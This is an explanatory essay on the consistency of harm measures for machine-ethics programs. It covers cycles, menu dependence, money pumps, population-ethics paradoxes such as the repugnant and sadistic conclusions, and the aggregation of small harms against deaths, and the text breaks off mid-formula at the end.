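# The consistency of harm-minimising measures in machine ethics

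## What a harm measure is and how one can be inconsistent

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral considerations into the decisions that machines make. One idea is to have a machine estimate the harm that would result from each available action and then take the least harmful one. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), lists several programs that follow a "principle of least bad consequence" and others that follow utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Both kinds of program need a harm measure, a rule that gives each option a number for the harm it results in, so that the program can rank its options. Such a rule can look sensible in every comparison and still rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

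Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a typical case. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead of it on a highway. It could alert its driver, Bob, but that would give him 10 seconds to react, and the car will crash in 8. The program instead steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. If the car had done nothing, both drivers would have fared much worse. Bob still complains that, with a warning, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without being hurt.

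### What goes into the number

To score the fence against the collision, the car's designer has to decide what counts as harm. A common answer in moral philosophy is a loss of welfare, meaning how good or bad a life is for the person who lives it, with 0 as neutral, so that a life at +40 is good and a life at −5 is bad. People disagree about what welfare consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three views, on which welfare is a matter of material conditions such as food and healthcare, of getting what one wishes for, or of a mental state such as happiness. If a crash leaves Bob uninjured but afraid of driving for years, it does him a good deal of harm on the mental-state view, even though it does none on an injury scale.

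Utility is the number that a decision rule gives to an outcome, and the designer chooses it. It is different from harm, though the two words are often confused. In an example about the speed of driverless cars, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a utility of 1 to a quick safe trip, 0.9 to a slower safe trip and −1,000,000 to a trip that kills the driver.

A harm measure also needs something to compare the outcome with, and this is what Bob and the manufacturer are really arguing about. Suppose Bob's welfare would be 60 after the fence, 20 after the collision and 90 after his own swerve. These are his potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to him under each action, whether or not anyone takes it. The fence leaves him 40 better off than the collision would have, but 30 worse off than the swerve would have. According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard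 and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted definition compares a person's welfare with what it would have been had the agent not acted, or more generally had it taken some default action. With "do nothing" as the default, the car did Bob no harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers and colleagues instead use a default level of utility and say an action harms someone when it causes an outcome below that level. They accept that people will disagree about where the level should be.

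Potential outcomes also pose a practical difficulty, because only one of them happens. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) illustrates this with a physician choosing between a new drug and the standard treatment. If she gives the new drug, she learns whether the patient survives on it, but never whether the same patient would have survived on the standard treatment.

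Bob also shares the road with others, so the designer needs a way to combine harms to different people. The obvious way is to add them up, which treats one person's harm of 1 like another's. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues point out that a sum ignores how harm is distributed. A policy that does 1 unit of harm to each of 1,000 people scores 1,000 whether those people are chosen at random or all belong to one poor minority. Uncertain harms raise a similar problem. The usual method is to multiply each harm by its probability and add the results, which gives the expected harm. A policy that is certain to do 1 unit of harm to one known person has an expected harm of 1, and so does a policy that gives each of 100 people a 1 in 100 chance of suffering that unit. Many people find the policy with a known victim much more troubling, even though the expected harm is the same.

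### What a consistent ranking requires

The program applies its measure to an option set, which is all the actions open to the agent in one choice. A car that can brake, swerve or hit the fence has an option set of three. The two most important properties of the ranking are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that the measure ranks any two options as better, worse or equal. For example, a harm of 3 is better than a harm of 7, and two harms of 4 are equal. Some theorists would rather leave certain pairs unranked. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If A does 3 units of harm, B does 5 and C does 9, then A must rank above C.

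A program that stores one fixed number for each option ranks the options completely and transitively, because ordinary numbers are ordered that way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, single numbers can represent a ranking only if it has both properties. A program can therefore be inconsistent only if it compares options two at a time by a rule that no fixed set of numbers would reproduce, or if the number it gives to one option depends on which others are available. Any measure that defines harm by comparison with the alternatives can have the second problem.

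### Three complaints that are easy to confuse

People who call a harm measure inconsistent may mean that it ranks options in a cycle, that its verdict changes when the available options change, or only that they cannot believe its verdicts.

A cycle is a ranking in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reasonable programming can lead to one. Suppose a programmer knows that her car's injury estimates are rough, and writes the following rule. If two plans differ by 5 points or more on the injury score, take the one with less injury. If they differ by less than that, treat the injuries as equal and take the one with the smaller repair bill. The car has three plans:

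| Plan | Injury score | Repair bill (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1,000 |
| B | 17 | 2,000 |
| C | 14 | 3,000 |

A and B are 3 points apart, and so are B and C, so the bill determines both rankings. A beats B, and B beats C. But A and C are 6 points apart, so injury determines the ranking and C beats A. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker whose preferences follow the same pattern. The drinker cannot taste one extra lump of sugar and so prefers to go without it, but can taste two extra lumps and likes them.

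Menu dependence means that the verdict between two options changes when someone adds or removes a third. Take a rule that scores each option by the largest loss it leaves any one person with, compared with the best that person could have had. Decision theorists call this minimax regret. Ann and Bo would have these levels of welfare:

| Option | Ann | Bo |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 |
| Y | 5 | 8 |
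| Z | 0 | 12 |

If only X and Y are available, X leaves Bo 4 short of his best outcome and Y leaves Ann 5 short of hers, so the measure favours X. Now add Z, which would give Bo 12. X then leaves him 8 short, while Y still scores 5 and Z scores 10 because of what it does to Ann, so the measure favours Y. Adding Z reverses the ranking of X and Y even though Z itself ranks last. The pairwise rankings don't form a cycle, since X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z.

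This is not obviously a fault. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims or values. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest turns down an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes it when there is also an orange. Adding the orange reverses her choice between the apple and nothing, but she isn't confused, because taking the last piece is rude. A defender of minimax regret can similarly reply that Bo could have had 12 under Z, so adding Z gives him more to complain about under X. In software this reply is weaker than it looks, because the option set may just be the plans that a search routine happened to generate. A hopeless plan among them could then determine which of two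 serious ones the car carries out.

A cycle is harder to excuse, and it also causes menu dependence. If plans A, B and C form a cycle, then whichever one a car picks, removing one of the others would change its choice. For example, if it picks A, it would have picked C had B been missing.

A measure can also be free of both faults and still be bad, as a program that ranked crashes by the alphabetical order of the victims' surnames would be. Critics of total welfare make this sort of complaint when they object that it leads to the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent lives. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019) gives Derek Parfit's original wording, in which the smaller population has at least ten billion people. Ranking populations by their total welfare is complete and transitive, but the critics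 object that hardly anyone can believe the result. A supporter of totals can accept that result, but a cycle is harder to accept, because when every option loses to some other option the ranking gives no guidance about which to take.

### The money pump

The most famous argument against cycles is the money pump, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. An agent with cyclic preferences pays at each step of a series of trades and ends up with what it had at the start. In Gustafsson's version, an academic in 1955 has an offer to be a full professor at 5,000 dollars (A), but she could instead be an associate professor at 5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at 6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C because the added prestige outweighs a small loss of pay, but she prefers C to A because the difference in pay is larger. The dean lets her swap A for C for a bribe of 20 dollars,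 then C for B for another 20, then B for A for 20 more. She ends up with A again but is 60 dollars poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

There is a well-known reply. If she knows what is coming, she can accept the first swap, refuse the second and stop at C. Gustafsson grants this, and changes the order of the offers:

1. She holds A. The dean offers to let her pay a small fee and keep A, which ends the matter.
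2. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, which also ends the matter.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to swap A for C.

Now she loses money because she looks ahead. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with a small fee. She prefers A to B by more than the fee, so she pays for a contract that she already had.

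The argument assumes that she is willing to pay at least a little for each thing she prefers, and that she judges each choice only by what is still open to her. Gustafsson says the aim is to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and that it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet such a dean.

An inconsistent harm measure can lead a program to replace a plan with a more harmful one through a series of apparent improvements. Suppose the car with the 5-point rule keeps one plan and replaces it whenever it finds one that is better under the rule. It starts with A, switches to C when it finds it, and then finds B, which beats C, and switches again. Finally it finds a new plan with a repair bill of 1,000 dollars and an injury score of 21. This plan is cheaper than B and its injury score is within 5 points of B's, so the car switches a third time. Each switch was an improvement under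 the rule, but the car ends up with the same repair bill as under A and more injury.

A person who went round this loop would probably notice and stop. Beckers and colleagues observe that automated systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to guide them, and that choices like the one in Bob's car are bound to come up often. A program applies the same rule every time, so if the loop occurred 100,000 times a year across a fleet, it would add 100,000 points of injury that no one had chosen to accept.

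The fleet would have a problem even without the loop. Suppose each car compares two plans and then compares the winner with the third. A car that starts with A and B ends with C, a car that starts with B and C ends with A, and a car that starts with A and C ends with B. Identical cars in identical situations would injure people differently because of the order in which the plans were stored in memory.

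### An early list of requirements

Researchers in machine ethics asked for consistency early on. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) sets out four qualities that a good theory of right action should have if a machine is to compute with it. The theory should be consistent, so that it never makes one action both right and wrong in the same circumstances. It should be complete, so that it tells us how to act in any ethical dilemma. It should also be practical enough for us to follow, and it should agree with the intuition of expert ethicists.

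Their idea of consistency is narrower than transitivity. A menu-dependent rule meets it, since the rule gives one answer for each set of options. A rule with a cycle would fail their completeness requirement, if it failed any, because it may not settle what to do when there are three options. Anderson and colleagues asked whether the relations between moral duties are transitive, but left the question open. They were building MedEthEx, a program that advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The question made little difference to this program, because each dilemma had only two possible actions and a cycle needs at least three.

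They also checked an existing theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism, against their list. This theory adds up the pleasure and displeasure that each action would bring to everyone it affects, and picks the action with the highest total. They judged it consistent and complete, and thought it could be made practical, but it failed on intuition because it would permit killing one person to save five.

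## Adding up welfare: the repugnant conclusion

Hedonistic act utilitarianism, which Anderson and colleagues judged consistent, uses the simplest harm measure. It adds up everyone's welfare and counts an option as more harmful when the total is lower. The hardest cases for this measure are decisions that change how many people will ever live. Greaves's *Population axiology* gives ordinary examples, such as how to divide life-saving resources between the old and the young, who may go on to have children. A program advising on this would have to compare populations of different sizes.

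A population's total welfare is the number of people times their average welfare. Because this total doesn't depend on which other options are available, the measure has neither cycles nor menu dependence. But ten people at 100 have a total of 1,000, while 1,001 people at 1 have a total of 1,001, so the measure ranks the second population higher, which is the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, paraphrases Parfit's description of a life barely worth living as one of assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

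### The mere addition paradox

People who have never thought of adding up welfare can be led to the same conclusion by an argument of Parfit's, the mere addition paradox. It compares three populations:

| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 at 100 and 10 at 50 | 1,500 | 75 |
| B | 20 at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

Each of these judgements looks plausible:

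1. A+ is at least as good as A. The only difference is ten extra people who have good lives and do nobody any harm.
2. B is better than A+. It has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and no inequality.
3. A is better than B, because the people in A have better lives.

They can't all be true if the ranking is transitive. The first two together make B better than A, and the third denies it.

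With these numbers, many people would give up the third judgement, since 20 people at 80 sounds like a fine outcome. But the argument can start again from B. Add 20 people at 40, then bring all 40 people to 64, which is again above the average. Each round doubles the population and leaves everyone with 80% of the previous welfare. After 21 rounds there are about 21 million people at 0.92. Anyone who accepts the first two judgements in every round must say that this population is better than the original ten people at 100.

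The version in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius, 2022) needs only one round, because it adds a much larger group of people whose lives are barely worth living. It also makes the original people slightly better off. For example, the first step replaces the ten people at 100 with ten people at 101 and another 1,000 at 1. This seems better, since the original ten gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. The second step replaces that population with 1,010 people at 2, which seems better again because everyone is equal and the total rises from 2,010 to 2,020. These two apparent improvements replace ten excellent lives with 1,010 lives barely worth living.

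### Averages, critical levels and the sadistic conclusion

One way to stop the argument is to rank populations by average welfare. A then ranks above B, and B ranks above A+, so the first judgement is false. Ranking by average welfare is as consistent as ranking by total welfare.

Ranking outcomes by average welfare has worse implications, though. If ten people have a welfare of 100 and we must add either one person at −50 or ten people at 50, the first option lowers the average to about 86 and the second lowers it to 75. By this measure, adding one miserable life is better than adding ten good ones. This is an example of what Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.

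Adding people who suffer can even raise the average. If ten people live at −100, adding ten more at −90 raises the average to −95. A machine that used this measure to minimise harm could improve its score by creating people whose lives are almost as bad as the worst existing ones. Whether adding someone counts as an improvement also depends on people whom nothing can now affect. Adding someone at 60 raises the average if everyone else is at 50 and lowers it if everyone else is at 100, even if the others lived in ancient Egypt. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, regards implications of this kind as fatal to average utilitarianism.

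Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a different fix, which subtracts a fixed critical level from each person's welfare before adding. With a critical level of 20, A scores 800, A+ scores 1,100 and B scores 1,200. Each of the first five rounds of Parfit's argument raises the score, ending with 320 people at about 33. The sixth round would add 320 people at about 16, each of whom would lower the score. The measure avoids the repugnant conclusion by treating the addition of lives between 0 and 20 as bad, even though those lives are good for the people who live them.

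This also leads to the sadistic conclusion. Adding one person at −50 lowers the score by 70, while adding ten people at 10 lowers it by 100, so the measure ranks adding the miserable life above adding the ten mildly good ones. Arrhenius points out a stronger version, in which a population of good lives ranks below a population of terrible ones. For example, ten people at −100 score −1,200, while 121 people at 10 score −1,210.

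Changing the critical level doesn't help much. If the level is 20, a population of 801 people at welfare 21 ranks above ten people at 100, by 801 to 800. As Greaves explains, a low critical level leads to something close to the repugnant conclusion, while a high one makes the sadistic conclusion worse, because even quite good lives then count as losses.

Other measures try to combine the total and the average. Yew-Kwang Ng's measure multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population but levels off. Arrhenius tests it on a population of one person with a welfare of 100, where each new person adds 0.9 times as much to the multiplier as the one before. Adding two people at +1 gives a score of about 92, and adding one person at −1 gives about 94. The measure ranks the second option higher, so it also leads to the sadistic conclusion.

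Theodore Sider's version avoids this by giving the best-off person full weight, the next person a little less, and so on down. But it favours inequality. If each weight is the previous one divided by 1.1, Greaves's pair, Jim at 100 and Bob at 20, scores about 118. Two people at 61 score about 116, although they have more welfare in total and share it equally. Sider offered the measure to show that a compromise could avoid the repugnant conclusion and still accept mere addition, not as a serious theory.

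### An impossibility theorem

Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that explain the pattern in these failures. Thomas restates six of them with short proofs in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. The third is especially useful because it doesn't assume that mere addition is harmless, an assumption that defenders of averages and critical levels reject.

The theorem applies to any transitive ranking of populations. Welfare comes in whole-number levels, where 1, 2 and 3 are lives barely worth living, −1 is a slightly bad life and some high level, say 100, is an excellent one. There are four conditions:

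- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with higher welfare is better.
- **Inequality aversion.** Take any high, middle and low level of welfare, and any number of people at the high level. There is some number of people at the low level for which moving both groups to the middle level would be at least as good.
- **Non-sadism.** Adding any number of people with positive welfare to a population is at least as good as adding any number with negative welfare.
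- **Non-extreme priority.** There is some number B such that, whoever else exists, B people at 100 and one person at −1 are at least as good as B + 1 people at 3.

According to the theorem, any ranking that meets all four conditions implies a version of the repugnant conclusion. In this version, there is some background population to which adding any number of excellent lives is worse than adding some number of lives at welfare level 3.

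The proof uses a chain of populations, each at least as good as the one before it. Suppose that 1,000 people are enough for non-extreme priority and that 100,000 are enough for inequality aversion.

| Population | Condition that makes it at least as good as the one above |
|---|---|
| 1,001 at 3 and 10 at 100 | (start) |
| 1 at −1 and 1,010 at 100 | Non-extreme priority |
| 100,000 at 1 and 1,010 at 100 | Non-sadism |
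| 101,010 at 2 | Inequality aversion |
| 101,010 at 3 | Egalitarian dominance |

The last step is a strict improvement, so by transitivity the last population is better than the first. Both contain at least 1,001 people at 3. If we treat those people as the background, adding ten excellent lives is worse than adding 100,009 lives at 3. The chain still works with larger numbers, if someone thinks the two conditions need them.

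Each measure so far must either imply the repugnant conclusion or violate at least one of the four conditions. The total meets all four conditions but implies the repugnant conclusion. The average, the critical level and Ng's compromise violate non-sadism, and Sider's measure violates inequality aversion. A rule that ranks populations by their worst-off member meets the first three conditions but violates non-extreme priority, because under it sparing one person a life at −1 outweighs any number of excellent lives.

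### Accepting the conclusion

The simplest option for someone who wants a consistent measure is to keep total welfare and accept what it implies. Greaves notes that every known theorem of this kind includes a condition ruling out the repugnant conclusion or a close variant, and that total welfare satisfies all the other conditions. Accepting the conclusion and its variants therefore avoids the inconsistency in all of these theorems.

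This position has become more respectable. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists argue that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, though they don't say that the conclusion is true. They include Greaves and Ng, who designed his compromise to avoid the conclusion.

Some philosophers go further and argue that the feeling of repugnance is a mistake. Greaves cites Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, who attribute it to bias. One suspected bias is that nobody can imagine a population of many billions. But the problem doesn't depend on huge numbers. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, compares ten people at a welfare level of 10, a decent quality of life, with 101 people at a level of 1, who are barely surviving in poverty. The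 second group still ranks higher by total welfare, with 101 against 100.

The total also has implications that are harder to accept. Compare ten people at 100 with a population in which 100 people live in agony at −100 and another 11,001 live at 1. The first population has a total of 1,000 and the second has 1,001, so the second ranks higher. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion, and Thomas finds it more troubling than the original. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) contains a theorem aimed at people who accept the repugnant conclusion. It replaces the ban on that conclusion with a weaker and more convincing condition. These people can still accept the total, but they also have to defend verdicts like the very repugnant conclusion.

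### Giving up transitivity

The philosopher Larry Temkin instead takes the paradox as a reason to doubt that "better than" is transitive. The three judgements about A, A+ and B each seem convincing and clash only if we assume transitivity, so we could keep all three by giving it up.

In his 2022 chapter, Arrhenius argues that this moves the problem to the question of what to do. Suppose that only three outcomes are available, and each is worse than one of the others. Under the usual rule, an action is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, and wrong otherwise, so all three actions are wrong. If we changed the rule so that no action is right or wrong in such cases, it would not count as wrong the choice of a fourth option in which everyone has a terrible life, though that choice is clearly wrong.

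He then drops "better than" altogether and rebuilds the paradox using only claims about which choices are wrong. His argument needs four options. With the numbers from his one-round version, they could be:

- **A:** 10 people at 100
- **Mixed:** 10 people at 101 and 1,000 at 1
- **C:** 1,010 people at 2
- **D:** 1,010 people at 3

Choosing C is wrong, because D has the same number of people, all better off. If C is wrong, then so is Mixed, which is less equal than C and has a lower average. If Mixed is wrong, then so is A, because Mixed improves on A for the ten people and adds only lives worth living. If A is wrong, then so is D, since no number of lives at 3 is preferable to ten excellent ones. Every option is therefore wrong, and the argument does not rely on transitivity.

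Arrhenius gives a similar proof for "better than". It replaces transitivity with the requirement that in any set of populations, at least one is no worse than any of the others. Someone who keeps all the judgements has to accept that, whichever population we choose, we could have chosen a better one, which doesn't help a program that has to act.

Greaves suggests that Temkin's arguments support menu dependence at least as well as they support intransitivity. Some measures of harm to particular people avoid the paradox through menu dependence, because they let the ranking of two populations depend on what else was possible.

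There are also less drastic options than giving up transitivity completely. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded the three judgements about A, A+ and B in Isabelle/HOL, software for checking proofs. One tool searched for a proof that the judgements contradict each other, and another searched for a model in which all of them hold. They repeated the search with several weaker requirements in place of transitivity:

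| Requirement on the ranking | What it allows or forbids | Can all three judgements hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | No |
| Interval order | Allows chains of ties that come from differences too small to notice | No |
| Quasi-transitivity | "Better than" is transitive, but "equally good" need not be | Yes |
| Acyclicity | No chain of "better than" leads back to its start | Yes |

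These results hold when the "best" option is one that is at least as good as every other. If "best" means only that no other option is better, quasi-transitivity blocks the paradox only when there is an endless series of better and better possible worlds. Full transitivity also blocks it in that case, but Parent and Benzmüller consider this solution questionable.

The judgements can be acyclic because the first is only that A+ is at least as good as A. We can call the two equally good and still hold that B is better than A+ and A is better than B. No option is then better than A, so a program could choose it.

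Quasi-transitivity is less useful to a program than the table suggests. Parent and Benzmüller rank possible worlds, and several worlds can contain the same population. If a program instead ranks the populations directly, quasi-transitivity implies that A is better than A+, because A is better than B and B is better than A+. This contradicts the first judgement.

Even acyclicity depends on A and A+ being exactly tied. Suppose the ten newcomers also raise the original people's welfare from 100 to 101. Most people who accepted the first judgement would now say A+ is better than A, and the three judgements would form a cycle again. The tie also leaves the program open to a money pump. It could swap A for the equally good A+, pay a little to get B and then pay again to get back to A.

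### Changing the conditions

The last kind of reply is to keep a complete and transitive ranking and give up one of the other conditions. Sakamoto shows that such a ranking can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while treating everyone alike. The same ranking can also ensure that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes an outcome worse, and that a gain to one person always makes it better if nobody loses. He gives two examples, each dropping a different condition.

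His first example gives up the idea that large enough gains to other people can make up for adding one person with a welfare of 0. It scores a population by adding two numbers. The first rises with total welfare but never passes a fixed ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, or 0 if anyone's welfare is 0 or below.

Suppose the ceiling is 100 and a total of T contributes 100 × T / (100 + T). Ten people at 100 then score about 91 for their total and 100 for their geometric mean, or 191 altogether. If we add one person at 0, the geometric mean drops to 0 and the score falls to 91. The score would stay below 100 even if the other ten were each at a million. Sakamoto describes a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people that one such life would ruin.

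His second example gives up continuity, the requirement that very small changes in welfare should not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. The example ranks outcomes by the welfare of the people at or below 0, and uses the people above 0 only to break ties. One extra life at −0.01 therefore makes things worse, however much the people above 0 gain.

Sakamoto himself calls these results unacceptable. He also proves that the impossibility returns under slightly stronger demands. One such demand is that adding the better of two groups of people to a population should never be worse than adding the other.

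Designers who want to add up welfare have even fewer options. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* cites a theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson about measures that rank outcomes by total welfare whenever the number of people is fixed. Under a mild technical condition, every such measure implies at least one of the two conclusions. A program that adds up welfare in ordinary cases therefore can't avoid both by using a special rule only when the number of people changes.

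Thomas's thesis questions the assumption that a finite series of small steps leads from an excellent life down to one barely worth living. Four of Arrhenius's six theorems, though not the third, make this assumption. Thomas describes a ranking for which it is false. He imagines that lives contain two goods, labelled "love" and "money", and that any amount of love outweighs any amount of money. Excellent lives contain some love and drab lives contain none, so no number of drab lives can add up to one excellent life. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions.

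It does violate the third theorem's inequality aversion, since no amount of money gained by others can make up for one person's loss of love. Thomas replies that this condition has little to do with equality. The more serious problem involves risk. If excellent lives always outweigh drab ones, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of an excellent population can seem to outweigh the certainty of ten times as many drab lives. Thomas finds that very hard to believe and uses a case of this kind against a similar view of Parfit's.

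Completeness is the other condition one could drop. Arrhenius admits that his theorem from 2000 fails without it, and Peter Eckersley has since used the theorems to argue that AI systems should not rank every pair of outcomes with certainty. But Arrhenius doubts that welfare alone could give us a reason to call a population of excellent lives incomparable with one of lives barely worth living. Dropping completeness also doesn't defeat every theorem. Sakamoto proves that even a ranking that leaves some populations uncompared cannot avoid both conclusions while keeping the two conditions that his examples give up and some weak requirements of equality and efficiency.

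## Adding up small harms: headaches, deaths and risks

Adding up harms raises problems even when the same people will exist whatever anyone does. If every harm counts for something, enough small harms add up to more than one great harm. Norcross argues in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998) that this is correct and that most people already hold views that imply it.

*Great Harms from small benefits grow* opens with Agnes, a young woman with a fever in a remote South American village. You have a dose of antibiotics that would save her life, but a billion people elsewhere will avoid a moderate 24-hour headache if and only if she dies. Suppose a death counts as 1,000,000 points of harm and a headache as 2. Saving Agnes results in 2 billion points of harm and letting her die results in 1 million, so a program that minimises total harm would let her die. Many people would say that no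 number of headaches could justify letting her die.

### Three comparisons that form a cycle

Norcross compares three outcomes:

- **A:** One person dies prematurely.
- **B:** Five million people each have a moderate headache for 24 hours.
- **C:** Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Anyone who would save Agnes however many headaches it caused thinks that A is worse than B.

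Suppose each of the five million could drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller, with a one-in-a-million risk of dying on the way. Hardly anyone thinks such a trip is foolish, so B seems worse than C.

We can compare C with A by imagining a cloud of deadly gas that we can direct either at one person, who will certainly die, or at five million people, who will each run a one-in-a-million risk of death. Dougherty (2013) explains in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that the second choice has the same expected utility as five certain deaths, and there is less than a 1% chance that nobody dies. Most people would direct the gas at the one person, so C seems worse than A.

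The three judgements form a cycle. Norcross accepts transitivity and the judgements about the gas and the pharmacy, and therefore concludes that five million headaches are worse than one death.

A program that adds up expected harm can't match all three judgements. A scores 1,000,000 points. C scores 5,000,000, because a one-in-a-million risk of losing 1,000,000 points comes to 1 point per person. B is worse than C only if a headache scores more than 1 point, but A is worse than B only if a headache scores less than a fifth of a point. Anyone who thinks the drive to the pharmacy is worth the risk is already scoring the headache above 1 point.

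### From a death to a headache in small steps

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) reaches the same conclusion without using risk. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but mild headaches in enough people are worse than one person's sprain. Enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle. The same reasoning applies to worse and worse injuries, up to some kind of mutilation, and enough mutilations are worse than one death. By transitivity, some number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

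One could try to break the chain by saying that a death is worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross replies that someone who says this must prefer the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe to a single death. The claim also has the same problem with risk as Thomas's "love" and "money". A program that minimises expected harm would tell everyone to stay away from the pharmacy, however small the risk of dying on the way. Norcross adds that raising a speed limit is sometimes the better policy, even though a few people die so that many can save a little time.

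The other response is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Stuart Rachels devised an argument for this, which Larry Temkin took up, about pain within a single very long life. A hundred years of pain very slightly less intense than agony seems clearly worse than one year of agony. Ten thousand years of slightly milder pain seems worse still. Further steps of this kind eventually lead to a pain no worse than a mild headache that lasts for an enormous length of time. Many people would choose that over the year of agony, even though every step towards it seemed to make things worse.

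Rachels's argument is stronger than the philosopher Warren Quinn's similar one about a "self-torturer". A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and receives 10,000 dollars each time he moves up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always moves up, but at 1,000 he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. Norcross answers that the man is screaming at 1,000 but not at 0, so some of the steps must make a difference, whether or not he notices it, and he may therefore be worse off after those steps despite the money. This answer doesn't work against Rachels's argument, because each step in it makes an obvious difference to how long the pain lasts.

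A more promising reply is that we can't trust our judgement about a headache lasting trillions of years, because nobody can imagine one. Tännsjö, Huemer and those who side with them say the same about huge populations. But accepting this reply means distrusting the judgement that many people hold most firmly.

Denying transitivity also leaves a decision-maker without a best option, as it did with populations. In another of Norcross's cases, the driver of a runaway trolley with three cars has three buttons. The left button kills one person, the middle one breaks the legs of a million people, and the right one gives ten billion people a mild headache. If the driver does nothing, one car goes down each track and all three harms occur. Suppose that one death is better than a million broken legs, which are better than ten billion mild headaches, which are better than one death. Doing nothing is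 clearly the worst option, but whichever button the driver pushes, another would have been better.

### Letting only similar harms compete

Many philosophers want a view between adding up all harms and adding up none. One such view is limited aggregation, on which small harms to many people can outweigh a larger harm to one person only if the harms are similar enough in size. In *Is close enough good enough?*, Brown (2019) discusses it as the "Close Enough View".

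This view is attractive because it fits what people say about a wide range of cases, such as that enough people losing their legs might outweigh one person's death, but no number of headaches could. It is also supported by what each person can fairly ask of us. Someone who is about to lose both legs can fairly ask us to weigh that loss against another person's life. Someone with a headache can't, even if a billion other people have headaches too.

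But the trolley driver's problem returns if we apply the view to two options at a time. Suppose a broken leg is close enough to a death, and a headache to a broken leg, but a headache is not close enough to a death. We then get a cycle among the three buttons, with the same structure as the one the 5-point rule produced.

We could remove the cycle by looking at all the options together. The driver would find the greatest harm that any one person faces and ignore every harm that is too small to weigh against it. Here the greatest harm is a death, so the headaches don't count and the driver should push the right button.

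Now suppose that the left track is closed, so nobody can die. The greatest harm is then a broken leg, so the ten billion headaches count again and the driver should push the middle button. This menu dependence is hard to defend here, because the option of killing someone shouldn't affect whether the driver breaks a million people's legs. Even if headaches don't matter when a life is at stake, the middle and right buttons both spare that life.

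Limited aggregation can avoid the cycle among A, B and C, but only once we decide how to count a risk. If a one-in-a-million risk is a tiny harm to each person, it is too small to be weighed against a death. A is then worse than C, and we should direct the gas at the crowd, which will kill five people on average. If we instead count the deaths that will almost certainly result, C is worse than B, and the five million people should stay at home with their headaches.

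Dougherty shows that this conflict doesn't depend on "better than" being transitive, or even on outcomes being better or worse. Imagine a patient who has swallowed poison. One antidote will certainly save him but leave him with a headache. Another will also cure the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. It seems fine to give him the second antidote. If so, it seems fine to give it to the next patient, and the next. After ten billion patients, about ten will have died, and the chance that nobody has died is less than 1 in 20,000. We have in effect given up a few lives to cure billions of headaches, which people refuse to do in Agnes's case.

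Derek Parfit held that we may usually ignore a tiny chance, but not when we will take it very many times. Dougherty replies that the risk to today's patient is the same whatever happened to yesterday's patient. If all the cured headaches together aren't worth all the risks together, then one cured headache isn't worth one risk.

Dougherty also considers the view that what matters is each person's prospects at the time. The risky antidote was a good bet for every patient, including those who died, while leaving Agnes without antibiotics was never a good bet for her. This view separates the two cases, but Dougherty doubts that the difference should matter so much. He asks why, if an action killed someone, it should help that it had once looked likely to benefit them.

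### Giving the same risk two weights

Beckers and colleagues give Norcross a different answer in *Quantifying Harm*. They say there is no cycle, because C stands for two different risks. People drive every day and learn from experience that it hardly ever kills anyone, so they treat the risk as roughly 0. The gas is new and frightening, so they treat its risk as larger than it is.

To put this into a harm measure, they borrow probability weighting from decision theory. Their formula for one person is:

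weighted expected harm = the sum, over all contexts u, of w(Pr(u)) × QH(u)

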